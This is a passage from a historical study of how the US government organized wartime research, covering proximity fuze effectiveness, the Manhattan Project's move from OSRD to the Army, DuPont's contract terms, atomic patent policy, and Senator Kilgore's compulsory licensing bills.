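The Navy made three APL scientists lieutenants, and APL sent them to the Pacific with the first 5,000 fuzed shells. One was James Van Allen, who later discovered the radiation belts around the Earth. On January 5, 1943, less than two and a half years after Section T began work, the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese bomber near Guadalcanal with its second salvo. Porter credits the ship with two aircraft, but Howeth and NavWeaps give one.

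Howeth reports that in 1943 ships fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed 5-inch shells at aircraft. The proximity-fuzed shells were a quarter of the total but got credit for 51 percent of the hits, which makes each one roughly three times as effective as a time-fuzed shell. After the war, Navy engineers used action reports to estimate a similar gain of about three to one. Both estimates depend on crews deciding, in the middle of a battle, which shell had brought down which aircraft.

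Other studies give different ratios. A Navy operations research group examined attacks on carrier task groups between October 1944 and March 1945. Gunners needed about 200 proximity-fuzed shells per aircraft against kamikazes, pilots who deliberately crashed into ships, compared with 1,000 time-fuzed shells. Against other attackers, they needed 550 and 1,000. The proximity fuze was therefore five times as effective as the time fuze against kamikazes but less than twice as effective against other planes, probably because a plane diving straight at a ship changed its range too quickly for time fuzes. The study covered only 24 kamikazes and 41 other planes. William O'Neil, chief scientist of the Center for Naval Analyses, considered these figures better than the alternatives but was not highly confident in any of them.

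The highest ratio comes from Ralph Baldwin, a veteran of the fuze program. He examined 278 aircraft shot down with proximity fuzes and concluded that time fuzes would have destroyed only 46 of them, a ratio of six to one. The ordnance specialist Will Jurens thinks Baldwin assumed that 70 percent of the fuzes worked. At 50 percent, the lowest rate the Navy would accept, the ratio falls to about four to one. The safest conclusion seems to be that proximity fuzes were two to five times as effective as time fuzes, depending on the attack.

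Some wartime claims were much less careful. A Pacific task group reported destroying 91 of 130 attacking aircraft, but crews commonly overcounted the planes they shot down, and the claim does not separate planes destroyed using the fuze from those destroyed by fighters and other guns. Parsons told Section T that delays in the program were equivalent to losing a battleship every three months, a cruiser every month and 150 lives a day. Porter remembered this as a way to motivate the staff, and gives no calculation behind it.

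For the first two years, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint American and British command, restricted the fuze to use over the sea because the enemy might recover an unexploded shell on land. They relaxed the restriction in the summer of 1944 to defend London against the V-1, because guns on the coast could fire over the Channel. Howeth reports that the share of flying bombs destroyed rose from 24 percent in the first week to 79 percent in the last month, which differs somewhat from Guerlac's figures. He attributes the rise largely to the fuze, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the SCR-584 and the other changes made that summer. The V-1 also flew straight and level, which made it an easier target than a piloted aircraft.

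A proximity fuze small and simple enough for Army howitzers passed its tests in September 1943, but the Army stockpiled it until the Combined Chiefs lifted the ban on its use in land warfare in December 1944. The fuze burst shells above the ground, so fragments could hit soldiers in foxholes that would have protected them from ordinary shells. In trials at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, about 80 percent of the fuzes worked, and fragments from shells bursting 50 to 100 feet up hit pine boards placed in shallow holes.

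American artillery then used the fuze in the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg that began that month. General George Patton said that "the funny fuze won the Battle of the Bulge for us." The trials make it credible that the shells were deadly to troops in the open or in foxholes, but there is no count of casualties by type of fuze to support Patton's claim about the battle. The fifteen months between the successful tests and combat resulted from a decision about secrecy, not from slow contractors.

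### A government laboratory with the same task

The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian government laboratory in Washington, joined Section T's work on the fuze in November 1940. For some months both groups explored a wide range of devices. In July 1941 they divided the work. Section T kept shells fired from guns, and the Bureau took bombs and rockets, which do not spin and put much less strain on the tubes.

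*Radio Proximity Fuzes*, a history by the Bureau's successor, NIST, dates the Bureau's first demonstration of the radio principle to February 1941, about two months before Section T heard a transmitter in flight. The Bureau already had experts on small radio sets because it had built instruments that sent weather readings from balloons. Its engineers tested their designs as thoroughly as Section T did, dropping 15,000 bombs and firing nearly 24,000 rockets from the ground. A small windmill in the nose eventually powered the fuze, so it had no current until it was in flight.

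Fuzes for bombs and rockets went into mass production and saw extensive use only toward the end of the war, and the Bureau's mortar fuze never reached full production. The services at first considered the fuzes unsafe and of limited value, and thought a high percentage malfunctioned, but combat experience changed their minds.

This delay had causes other than government ownership. The Navy gave the shell fuze the highest priority because it wanted that fuze most urgently. The Army put most of its early effort and money into a photoelectric fuze, which NDRC did not abandon until October 1943. The ban on use over land also applied to the targets for which bomb fuzes were most useful. The quality of the two groups' work is hard to compare because they made different devices for different weapons, and no one seems to have compared their failure rates under the same conditions.

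The two laboratories also worked in much the same way. The Bureau hired universities and companies for parts of the job. The *Catalog of OSRD Reports* lists contracts with Emerson Radio and the University of Florida, as well as pilot production of a bomb fuze by Bowen and Company. Someone who worked under Harry Diamond, the Bureau's director of fuze research, recalled a "madhouse" in which "nobody knew who was in charge and nobody cared." Civil servants could evidently be as informal as Tuve's physicists when they had money and an urgent problem. The comparison is better evidence for generous funding, heavy testing and access to industry, which both groups had, than for choosing contractors over government laboratories.

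### The Navy takes over the contract

OSRD gave up APL on December 1, 1944, when the laboratory began working directly for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance under a research contract. By then the basic invention was finished, and much of the remaining work was adapting the fuze to more guns and supervising factories, in support of purchases the armed services were already making. OSRD was also preparing to close, and the Navy wanted to keep the laboratory's staff together to work on new problems, starting with guided missiles to defend ships. These circumstances probably explain the timing better than any dissatisfaction with OSRD.

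Johns Hopkins continued to run APL after the Navy became its customer, so APL did not become a Navy laboratory. But the Navy planned to move quality control to the Naval Ordnance Laboratory and to write specifications strict enough to make manufacturers responsible for fuzes that failed.

Military work came to dominate the Bureau of Standards after the war, and in 1953 an outside committee recommended that it return to its civilian duties. About 2,000 of its staff moved to other agencies. Some 1,600 of them came from the three divisions that worked on fuzes, and those divisions became an Army laboratory.

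## The atomic project moves from contracts to the Army, 1940 to 1946

OSRD kept the proximity fuze laboratory until the basic invention was finished, but it gave up atomic research in the spring of 1943, more than two years before the first bomb test. By then it had signed over 100 atomic contracts with nearly 50 contractors, worth about $19 million in total, according to Gross and Sampat. OSRD had spent $28 million on radar by April 1943, so atomic research was one of its larger programs but not unusually large. The factories that followed cost more than a hundred times as much as the research.

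### Uranium research under contract

Federal support for this research began before NDRC existed. In 1939, at the urging of the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The Army and Navy gave it $6,000 for materials. Tight secrecy began under civilian control, after NDRC absorbed the committee in June 1940. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Bush then removed the committee's military members, barred foreign-born scientists from membership, and blocked further publication on uranium.

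A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. For a bomb, physicists wanted uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is only slightly heavier and chemically identical, so chemistry cannot separate the two. A single 1940 instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a pile, as physicists called the first nuclear reactors. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium, but in early 1941 nobody had built a working pile.

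NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether any of this would matter in the war. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. In May and July 1941, committees under the physicist Arthur Compton, the brother of MIT's president, recommended more research but did not promise a bomb soon. A British report that reached Bush in July was much more definite. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

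Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9. The President told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without further permission. He also let Bush discuss construction with the Army.

In late November Bush took the uranium work out of NDRC and put it directly under himself as Section S-1. He made three physical scientists responsible for research: Harold Urey at Columbia, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and Arthur Compton at Chicago. A separate planning board of engineers, under Eger Murphree of Standard Oil, was to prepare for pilot plants, small factories for testing a process before using it at full scale.

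By May 1942, S-1 was supporting five methods. Three separated uranium-235. A centrifuge spun uranium gas so that the heavier molecules moved outward. Gaseous diffusion pushed the gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more often. The electromagnetic method used a magnet to bend a beam of charged atoms, deflecting the lighter ones more. The other two methods made plutonium in piles that used either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. Some accounts treat the piles as one method and count four in total.

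Conant compared the five methods to horses in a race. In February he had hoped one would pull ahead by July 1, and he thought OSRD could finish the research on all five for $10 million to $17 million, according to the Energy Department's page *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. By May 14 he considered them about equally likely to succeed. Taking them all to production would cost $500 million, but dropping any one might cause a serious delay, and Germany might already be ahead. Merle Tuve used the same reasoning when he paid five companies to make tubes for the proximity fuze, but he was not paying for five different kinds of factory.

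### Why Bush wanted the Army

Bush proposed that the Army build the plants. On December 16, 1941, he told Vice President Henry Wallace and Secretary of War Henry Stimson that OSRD should handle the physics, the engineering plans and the pilot plants, at a cost of $4 million or $5 million, and that the Army should take over when full-scale construction began. He repeated the suggestion to Roosevelt in March. The main source for these events is *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the government released in August 1945. Its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, had been a member of S-1.

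The expected cost was one reason for moving the project to the Army. Conant's estimate of $500 million was more than three times what OSRD spent on all its work in fiscal year 1942–43. OSRD also had no construction organization, while the Army Corps of Engineers was building bases and munitions plants across the country. According to the Department of Energy history, the project went to one of the armed services for security, and to the Corps in particular for its skill in construction.

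The plants would also need scarce metals, machinery and labor. In June 1942 Bush, Conant and General Wilhelm Styer, who was following the program for the Army, warned that moving quickly would interfere with other war work. The War Department was better placed than a small civilian agency to win disputes over these resources.

The Army could also pay for the project quietly. In an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project, Kenneth Nichols, the officer who managed much of the work, said that the President saw estimates of the full cost and the Secretary of War arranged the money as the project needed it. The project kept enough on hand to cover its commitments and the cost of shutting down, but did not ask at the outset for enough to finish.

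Results from Chicago soon showed how far the laboratories were from a factory. On December 2, 1942, Compton's group achieved the first controlled chain reaction in a pile that ran at no more than 0.2 kilowatt. The Smyth Report states that making one gram of plutonium a day requires 500 to 1,500 kilowatts. Taking 1,000 kilowatts as a middle value, the calculation is:

daily output = 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002 gram

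time to make 5 kilograms = 5,000 ÷ 0.0002 = 25 million days, or about 68,000 years

This agrees well with Gross and Sampat's figure of 70,000 years for a bomb's worth of plutonium. The engineers who designed the chemical plant had to work from experiments on half a milligram of plutonium. Smyth wrote that no sane engineer would attempt such a scale-up in one step in peacetime.

### How the transfer happened

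Roosevelt approved the plan for Army construction on June 17, 1942. The next day the Corps of Engineers told Colonel James Marshall to form a new district for the project. The district became official on August 13 and was named the Manhattan District because Marshall's headquarters were in New York. The Army took over engineering design, procurement and the choice of sites, with $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. S-1 kept university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million.

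The divided arrangement went badly that summer. Marshall wanted further study before buying a site in Tennessee, but the scientists wanted to buy it immediately. Nobody below the top policymakers could settle disputes between S-1 and the Army, and the project could not get a high enough priority for materials. Bush and the Army agreed that another officer should take charge.

On September 17 the Army appointed Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, to lead the project. Within two days he moved to acquire the Tennessee site and obtained a better priority rating. On September 23 Stimson, Bush and other leaders set up a Military Policy Committee to supervise the project, and Groves carried out its decisions. Bush chaired the committee, Conant was his alternate, and the other members were a general and an admiral.

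Bush thus headed the committee that supervised the general taking over his program. He had planned the transfer for months and kept a good deal of influence afterward, unlike Van Manning, the civilian director who lost the poison gas chemists to the Army in 1918 despite his objections.

The research contracts moved last. OSRD began ending its atomic contracts around December 1942, and the Army replaced them with its own. The National Archives dates the Army's takeover of the contracts to March 31, 1943, while the Smyth Report and the Department of Energy give May 1. Some accounts date the transfer to 1942, when command changed, rather than 1943, when the Army took over the contracts. The S-1 committee met for the last time in September 1943, according to the Department of Energy. OSRD later signed a few more atomic contracts when the Army wanted to conceal its interest in a subject.

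### Army command and private operators

Groves set out to choose among the production methods by the end of 1942. In November the Military Policy Committee dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and decided to take gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the graphite pile toward full-scale plants without the usual pilot stage. On December 28 Roosevelt approved the program, for which Bush's report listed $500 million in costs.

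The Manhattan District relied on contractors as heavily as OSRD did. An official patent history by the Manhattan District (1946) counts 2,424 contracts, made up of 1,390 prime contracts and 1,034 subcontracts. OSRD made slightly more for all its research, not counting subcontracts. Many of the Army's contracts were for ordinary equipment, but the project did not replace private organizations with government ones.

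The government owned the project's main production plants, and contractors ran them. At the Tennessee site, later called Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant and Union Carbide ran the diffusion plant. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Hanford's construction camp housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. That was about twelve times the staff of the Radiation Laboratory at MIT.

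The government did use compulsion to get the land. In early 1943 it told about 1,500 residents of the Hanford area that it had acquired their property under its war powers. These farmers and townspeople had much less choice about their part in the Manhattan Project than the corporation that built on their land.

### DuPont's terms

DuPont did not want the job because it already had as much war work as it could easily handle, and its managers thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. Groves told the company's president, Walter Carpenter, that Roosevelt, Stimson and General Marshall personally considered the work of the utmost importance, and that no other company was as well qualified. DuPont agreed on that understanding.

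The contract reimbursed all of DuPont's costs and paid it a fixed fee of one dollar. It also included allowances for administration and other general expenses, based on the company's usual accounting. Independent accountants were to audit these allowances, and DuPont had to return whatever it did not spend. The contract was designed to leave DuPont with no surplus, unlike OSRD's flat overhead rates, which had left some contractors with one.

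DuPont took a fee of one dollar, insisting on no profit and no patent rights. *The Manhattan Project* explains that the company was still sensitive about charges that it had profiteered in the First World War. DuPont also promised to leave the bomb business afterward. In return for giving up profit, it asked the government for the greatest possible protection against losses, since nobody could predict the hazards of the work. The arrangement spared DuPont almost all the financial risk of building an unproven and dangerous plant.

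DuPont kept considerable influence over the design. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had built the first pile, proposed the main processes and reviewed DuPont's designs. In November 1942 the laboratory preferred to cool the Hanford piles with helium. DuPont at first accepted this, then chose water, partly because helium might leak and the large blowers it required would take too long to get. A group of Chicago physicists under Eugene Wigner had already worked out many of the ideas for a water-cooled pile. By 1945, according to the Smyth Report, there was general agreement that DuPont had chosen well.

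Some of the Chicago scientists had hoped to build and run the plants themselves and were disappointed to learn that a private firm would do it. As a compromise of sorts, DuPont built a smaller plutonium plant in Tennessee, and the university ran it with many DuPont engineers on loan, who trained there for Hanford.

DuPont left Hanford in 1946, and General Electric took over. When the government wanted another large atomic plant a few years later, DuPont again accepted a one-dollar fee and gave up all patents, as Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports. DuPont's president said the company had not wanted this job either.

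### Los Alamos and secrecy

The University of California's contract to manage Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, began in 1943. The university handled payroll and purchasing, while the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the research and reported to Groves. Army guards controlled who entered the site.

Groves at first wanted the senior scientists to become Army officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, both from the Radiation Laboratory, objected. In February 1943 Groves and Conant agreed to let Los Alamos start as a civilian laboratory, with a change to military status possible the next year. Bacher joined on the condition that his appointment would end if the laboratory became military. The Army never made the change, though it later assigned many enlisted technicians to Los Alamos. The scientists could bargain because Groves could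 not easily replace them.

They had less success resisting compartmentalization, which was much like OSRD's need-to-know rule, except that Groves enforced it across whole plants and towns. Many workers learned what they had been making from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the project had its own counterintelligence group, which officially belonged to Army intelligence but in practice answered to Groves.

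Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow fairly open discussion within Los Alamos, where physicists, chemists and explosives experts had to solve problems together. Communication with colleagues elsewhere remained restricted. Edward Condon, a former member of S-1 who had become Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned within weeks of arriving, largely because of the security rules. He could leave because he was a civilian employee of a contractor.

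The Energy Department's history calls secrecy a "blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Secrecy probably sped up the work, but it also kept most of Congress from examining a program that spent about $2.2 billion. Harry Truman received a complete account only after he became President in April 1945.

### State ownership of war plants

The atomic plants were among many that the government owned during the war. In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, set up the Defense Plant Corporation to pay for factories that private investors considered too risky. The new corporation financed about 2,300 projects for roughly $7 billion, usually keeping ownership and leasing the plants to companies. By the end of the war the government owned nearly all the country's synthetic rubber capacity and most of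 its magnesium capacity. The Army also owned dozens of explosives and ammunition plants that DuPont and other firms operated.

Companies accepted this because they might otherwise have owned a factory they could not use after the war. The Defense Plant Corporation often gave its tenants an option to buy, and many of its plants became privately owned after 1945. Drug companies paid for their own early work on producing penicillin from mold, partly because they could hope to sell the drug after the war, though the Defense Plant Corporation later helped with construction. A plutonium plant, however, had no civilian customers, and after 1946 no company could legally buy one.

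### Who owned the inventions

In the summer of 1942, Roosevelt ordered that patents should give the government as much control of the atomic project as possible. In response, OSRD converted its atomic contracts to the short form, which let the government decide who owned an invention, and applied the new terms retroactively to the start of each contract. The government placed all its atomic patent rights in the custody of OSRD's director, Bush, who continued to hold them after the Army took over the contracts.

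Companies could keep some rights to their inventions, because the Manhattan District distinguished between the use of an invention in the atomic field and its use elsewhere. If a pump manufacturer developed a leakproof seal for a uranium plant, and the seal would also work in refrigerators, the government would normally take title and decide who could use the seal in atomic plants. If the contract mainly required the company to adapt one of its own products, the company kept at least the sole right to use and license the seal outside the atomic field. If the Army had given the company a lot of secret technical knowledge, the company was guaranteed only a nonexclusive license for refrigerators. A pure research contract guaranteed it no rights, though officials could still grant it some. A supplier of standard goods did not have to give up its inventions.

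Some firms negotiated other terms. General Electric initially insisted on keeping title to inventions that were not important to the project. At Hanford, DuPont refused both patent rights and responsibility for reporting inventions. Before its employees signed patent applications, it wanted a formal statement from a University of Chicago representative that nobody at the university had made the invention. The company evidently wanted to avoid disputes over credit as well as accusations of profiteering.

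By the end of 1946 the Manhattan District had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications. A 1940 law let the Commissioner of Patents order applicants to keep the contents secret. But patents were a weak way to control a weapon, because they normally expired after seventeen years and an American patent had no force in other countries.

Congress gave the government much stronger control in the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The act made a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and of all facilities that produced it in significant quantities, except small research reactors. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to transfer the ore. The act also ended private patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material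 or for atomic weapons, and provided compensation for owners of existing patents.

The main fight in Congress was over military influence. Bush and Conant had supported an earlier bill that would have allowed officers to serve on the commission, and many atomic scientists campaigned against it. Both sides accepted a government monopoly on fissionable material. The final act gave control to five civilian commissioners, who took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

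The commission still hired contractors. General Electric continued to run Hanford, and the University of California continued to run Los Alamos. The act allowed them to manage government plants but prohibited them from owning the material or competing with the government. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear power reactors under license.

### Was the Manhattan Project a takeover?

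Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that people who want a government program to build advanced AI often cite the Manhattan Project. The arrangements for that project and for OSRD's other work had more in common than the labels "state takeover" and "private research" suggest.

| | OSRD's other programs | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in command? | Civilian scientists under Bush | General Groves, supervised by a committee under Bush |
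| Who employed the researchers? | Mostly universities and firms | Mostly universities and firms, with some soldiers and civil servants |
| Who owned the plant? | Usually universities and firms, though the government paid for much of the equipment | The government owned the main production plants and Los Alamos |
| Who held the patents? | Most firms could keep theirs, while the government normally held those from large university laboratories | Normally the government, with some rights for firms outside the atomic field |
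| Who bought the product? | Mostly the Army and Navy | The Army, which also directed production |
| What did it cost? | About $517 million, mostly for research and development | About $2.2 billion, including plants, towns and production |

The Manhattan Project cost about four times OSRD's total spending of $536 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable because OSRD's leaves out most of the weapons that the services bought after the research was done. The services spent $3 billion on radar alone, more than the atomic bomb cost, yet private companies made the radar and the government did not monopolize it after the war. So total cost can't explain why the atomic project took a different form.

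Secrecy alone can't explain the move to the Army either. The proximity fuze was also highly secret, yet private factories made it under the supervision of a university laboratory. Secrecy does help explain why Bush wanted one of the services to run the atomic plants, because a $2 billion project would have been much harder to hide in the budget of a small civilian agency.

The most important difference was that there was no atomic industry to hire. Radio companies could convert their factories to radar and back again after the war, but no company had a plutonium plant or could expect to sell plutonium to anyone but the government. The plants also had to be huge, isolated and ready before the research was finished, and DuPont would not take the risk of an accident or a failed process. Under those conditions the government was bound to pay for the plants and very likely to own them.

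These conditions did not necessarily require the Army to take over the research as well. In OSRD's other programs, the services generally bought the weapons while OSRD kept its research contracts. There was a good argument for unified command in the atomic project, because Groves had to settle the plants' design while scientists were still testing the processes. But factories were also making proximity fuzes while the design changed, and OSRD kept the fuze laboratory for more than two years after production began. OSRD could probably have kept the atomic laboratories longer too, though coordination and secrecy would have been harder.

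No university or major contractor lost its business to the Manhattan Project. The Army took command of a research program the government was already funding, built new plants, and persuaded companies to run them. The 1946 act intervened much more by excluding private owners from an entire industry. Wartime urgency can't explain the act, because Congress passed it a year after Japan surrendered, out of concern about who would control atomic weapons in peacetime.

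## Critics, refusals and the rival plan for compulsion, 1942 to 1945

DuPont could set terms for building Hanford because the government needed its consent. In August 1942, while the Army was still organizing the atomic project, Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia proposed an agency that often would not have needed a company's consent. His bill would have created an Office of Technological Mobilization with the power to make companies share their patents and trade secrets. A second bill, in February 1943, would have given a similar office control of inventions made with federal help. Congress passed neither, but no other wartime proposal challenged OSRD's way of working so directly.

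The Wilson Quarterly's *Changed Partnership* describes Kilgore as a small-town lawyer, a New Deal Democrat and a firm ally of organized labor. According to Physics Today's *NSF and postwar US science*, he had become convinced that the country needed stronger scientific resources for national defense. The office he proposed would have conducted research itself as well as funding and coordinating the work of others, so it could have run the kind of government laboratories that Bush had avoided.

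### What the bills would have compelled

Corry's *Compulsory Licensing of Patents* (1958), a legislative history written for a Senate subcommittee, quotes the patent sections of both bills. The 1942 bill directed the office to remove obstacles to better products and processes by "compelling the licensing of all patents, secret processes, and special technical information." The office would set reasonable compensation for the owner, and the courts could review it.

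The words "secret processes" probably mattered more than the word "patents." Suppose a chemical company has patented a plastic for aircraft windows and also has an unpublished way to halve the waste from making it. Under the patent act of 1910, as strengthened in 1918, the Army could already hire a rival to make the plastic for its bombers and leave the patent owner to sue the United States. But the Army could not make the company explain how to reduce the waste. Kilgore's office could have ordered the company to license both the patent and the method to the government, and apparently to other private firms too.

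The same section also authorized "similar vigorous action" against every other obstruction to technical efficiency in war production, but it did not define "obstruction". An ambitious administrator might have applied the term to a laboratory working on the wrong problem or a company that would not release its engineers, though a court might have disagreed.

At the hearings, Kilgore described something milder than the bill's text. He wanted "an honest way of infringing on a patent" for the government's benefit, limited to emergencies. He asked one witness whether anyone could object to licensing the manufacture of a patented article, with a royalty fixed by the Court of Claims, where the inventor would not otherwise cooperate. He also admitted that part of the bill was not as well drafted as it should be. The bill did not require the office to show that an owner had refused to cooperate, or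 even to ask for cooperation first.

Other members of Congress proposed narrower powers in 1942. A bill from Senators O'Mahoney, Bone and La Follette would have let the President suspend patent owners' right to stop production of goods needed for the war. Representative Kramer's bill would have required the President to try every other way of getting a license on fair terms before compelling one.

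| | Who would act | What they could reach | What the owner would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts of 1910 and 1918 (already law) | The government and its suppliers | Patented inventions, for government use | Compensation, by suing the United States |
| O'Mahoney bill, February 1942 | The President | Patents on goods needed for the war, with power to take others | A reasonable royalty from infringers |
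| Kramer bill, March 1942 | The President | Patents needed immediately, after other means had failed | A royalty set by the President, with a right to sue for more |
| Kilgore bill, August 1942 | A new office | All patents, secret processes and technical information | Reasonable compensation, subject to court review |
| Kilgore bill, February 1943 | A new office | Inventions from research with federal support since May 27, 1941 | No exclusive rights, with the office setting license terms |

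The 1943 bill was potentially a greater threat to OSRD's existing contracts. It would have given the new office the exclusive right to license any invention from research to which the government had contributed "any money, credit, physical facilities, or personnel" since May 27, 1941, when Roosevelt declared a national emergency. OSRD was created a month later. Nearly all its industrial contractors had signed the long form, which gave them first right to patent their inventions. The bill would have taken away much of what they had bargained for, even on completed contracts.

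The bill also set no minimum for the government's contribution. If a company had spent $900,000 of its own on an instrument and $10,000 of OSRD's, the office could still claim the exclusive right to license the result. It could grant only nonexclusive licenses, and only after finding that they would not promote a monopoly.

### Supporters, opponents and the end of the bills

The 1942 hearings ran from October 13 to December 19. Most witnesses discussed mobilizing the country's resources in general and said little about patents. The shipbuilder Henry Kaiser and A. F. Whitney, president of the Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen, supported compulsory licensing. Robert Brown, a consultant to the War Production Board, which directed industrial production, supported it if there were adequate safeguards.

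Major General Oliver Echols, in charge of equipment for the Army Air Forces, told the senators that a central research office with "these vast powers" would not help the war effort. Jerome Hunsaker, chairman of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, opposed the patent powers. His position gave him a seat on OSRD's advisory council, so he had a stake in the existing arrangements. Warren Watson, secretary of the Manufacturing Chemists' Association, cited earlier statements to Congress from the Army, the Navy and the War Production Board that patents were not significantly impeding the war effort.

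Watson represented companies with valuable patents, but the statements he cited are harder to dismiss, because the armed services were the buyers and would have gained most from breaking a patent that was holding up production. But some people in industry did see a problem. Zay Jeffries, chairman of the toolmaker Carboloy, testified on the O'Mahoney bill that he would let the President seize any patent for war production, perhaps without compensation, because negotiating a price took time.

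Senators held further hearings on the 1943 bill into May 1944. Vice President Henry Wallace argued that every business should have access to patents and research developed at government expense. Thurman Arnold, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought nonexclusive licenses would help small firms. Industry, trade associations, the military and many scientists opposed the bill, though scientists argued among themselves about Kilgore's plans.

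Corry records no action on either bill after the hearings, so Congress never voted on the choice between contracts and compulsion. Kilgore's colleague introduced the 1942 bill only four months before that Congress ended, which hurt its chances. But Congress had time to pass the 1943 bill, which probably failed mainly because the services did not want it. They already had the 1910 act for patents and OSRD for research. By the spring of 1943 the Army had ordered more than a thousand SCR-584 radars and the proximity fuze had shot down its first aircraft, so it was hard to argue that voluntary contracts were failing.

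Both bills led, through the later fight over peacetime science, to the National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950 to support research. The agency treats them as early steps toward its founding, but the 1942 bill's patent section was about war production, and reading it only as an early plan for a science foundation makes it seem much milder than it was.

Compulsion would have helped most where a company refused to share something that another company could use from a written description alone. It would have helped much less with microwave radar, because manufacturers had to send engineers to MIT to learn how to build it. An office could order a company to hand over its drawings, but it could not easily tell whether the company's engineers were explaining everything they knew. Kilgore had a stronger case about the years after the war, when a company that held title under the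 long form could charge the public for an invention the public had paid to develop.

### Where the money went

Kilgore's allies complained about monopoly, and they could point to how OSRD distributed its money. Ten universities received 61.5 percent of the money it committed and ten firms received another 12.5 percent, which left 26 percent for everyone else. Those twenty recipients averaged 3.7 percent each. If the March 1944 count of about 330 participating companies and institutions is a fair guide to the whole war, the remaining 300 or so averaged less than 0.1 percent each.

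The money was also concentrated geographically. Massachusetts, with about 3 percent of the country's population, held 32.6 percent of the weapons contracts by value. Gross and Sampat find that ten states accounted for 90 percent of spending in both the weapons and the medical branches. Bush's staff were aware of the issue before the United States entered the war. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* cites a document on "Geographical Distribution" in the agency's contract files, dated September 26, 1941.

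OSRD defended its choices on grounds of speed, which favored institutions that already had the people and equipment. Speed explains a good deal of the concentration, but much of the Massachusetts figure comes from the decision to put the Radiation Laboratory there. OSRD spent about ten times as much on weapons as on medicine, so roughly $487 million of its $536 million went to weapons. Massachusetts's share of that would be about $159 million, of which the Radiation Laboratory accounted for about $100 million. If NDRC had put the laboratory at Bolling Field in Washington, as it first planned, Massachusetts would have looked much less dominant.

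The figures also exaggerate how much of the work MIT's own faculty did. Most of the laboratory's scientists came from elsewhere, and a physicist from an Iowa college counted toward MIT's total while he worked at the laboratory. This only partly answers the critics, because his college still lost a physicist.

Medicine is a useful check on the argument from speed. The medical branch had no equivalent of the Radiation Laboratory, and outside committees graded its proposals, yet ten states received 90 percent of its money. This suggests that the concentration mostly reflected where researchers and hospitals already were. It could also mean that reviewers from leading medical schools preferred proposals from people they knew. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

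Smaller universities and companies had a more specific complaint about how OSRD found its contractors. Jewett had written to hundreds of colleges in 1940, but Conant sent his detailed questions to only fifty, so the rest had less chance to explain what they did unusually well. The later survey of industry favored large firms because OSRD wanted companies that could manufacture as well as do research.

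One exception was the University of Nebraska's contract for arsenic compounds. Small institutions were also riskier choices, because few had backers like MIT's who could guarantee salaries when federal money was late. OSRD might have reduced this disadvantage by paying small contractors in advance.

### Advisers from the institutions that were paid

The people who recommended contracts often came from the institutions that received them. Five of the original NDRC's eight members came from MIT, Harvard, the Carnegie Institution, Bell Labs and Caltech. Most of the money from the two largest divisions, radar and rockets, went to MIT and Caltech. Gross and Sampat add that NDRC found many of its first recruits through its members' personal networks.

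OSRD could reply that it had little choice. Most of the country's leading physicists had been involved in its research even before Pearl Harbor, so a rule against advisers with ties to a contractor would have excluded most of the people able to judge a physics proposal. Committee members served without pay, and contractors were not supposed to profit. Compton also stayed out of the formal decision to place the Radiation Laboratory at MIT.

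These safeguards were real but limited. Compton's abstention left the decision to colleagues who knew him well. The rule against profit kept a university from making money on a contract, but the university could still gain staff, equipment and reputation. Bush believed that nobody could sensibly bid for research, so there were no competing prices to show whether a friend had been overpaid.

The better defense of particular choices is that they worked, since MIT produced the radar and the Carnegie Institution's group produced the fuze. But this does not show that another university would have failed, and it gives no protection against advisers with worse judgment. Scientists outside the contractors' circle could more easily have given a second opinion on large, long-running laboratories, where more money was at stake, than on small, urgent projects.

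Owens's *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* compares OSRD with the War Industries Board, which had coordinated American industry in the First World War. Both relied on private elites for national planning and tried to keep politicians and other officials from interfering. OSRD had much more power because it could place contracts, while the earlier board could do little more than advise. Owens argues that OSRD's method of managing research from Washington and leaving the work to private contractors mobilized people quickly but encouraged such arrangements to multiply without control. Bush was disappointed by that growth and by the failure of civilian oversight.

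Kilgore objected that private contractors had too much control over publicly funded inventions. Owens is more concerned with a related weakness: what happened when the small group of people who trusted one another no longer ran the system.

### Caltech's rocket factory

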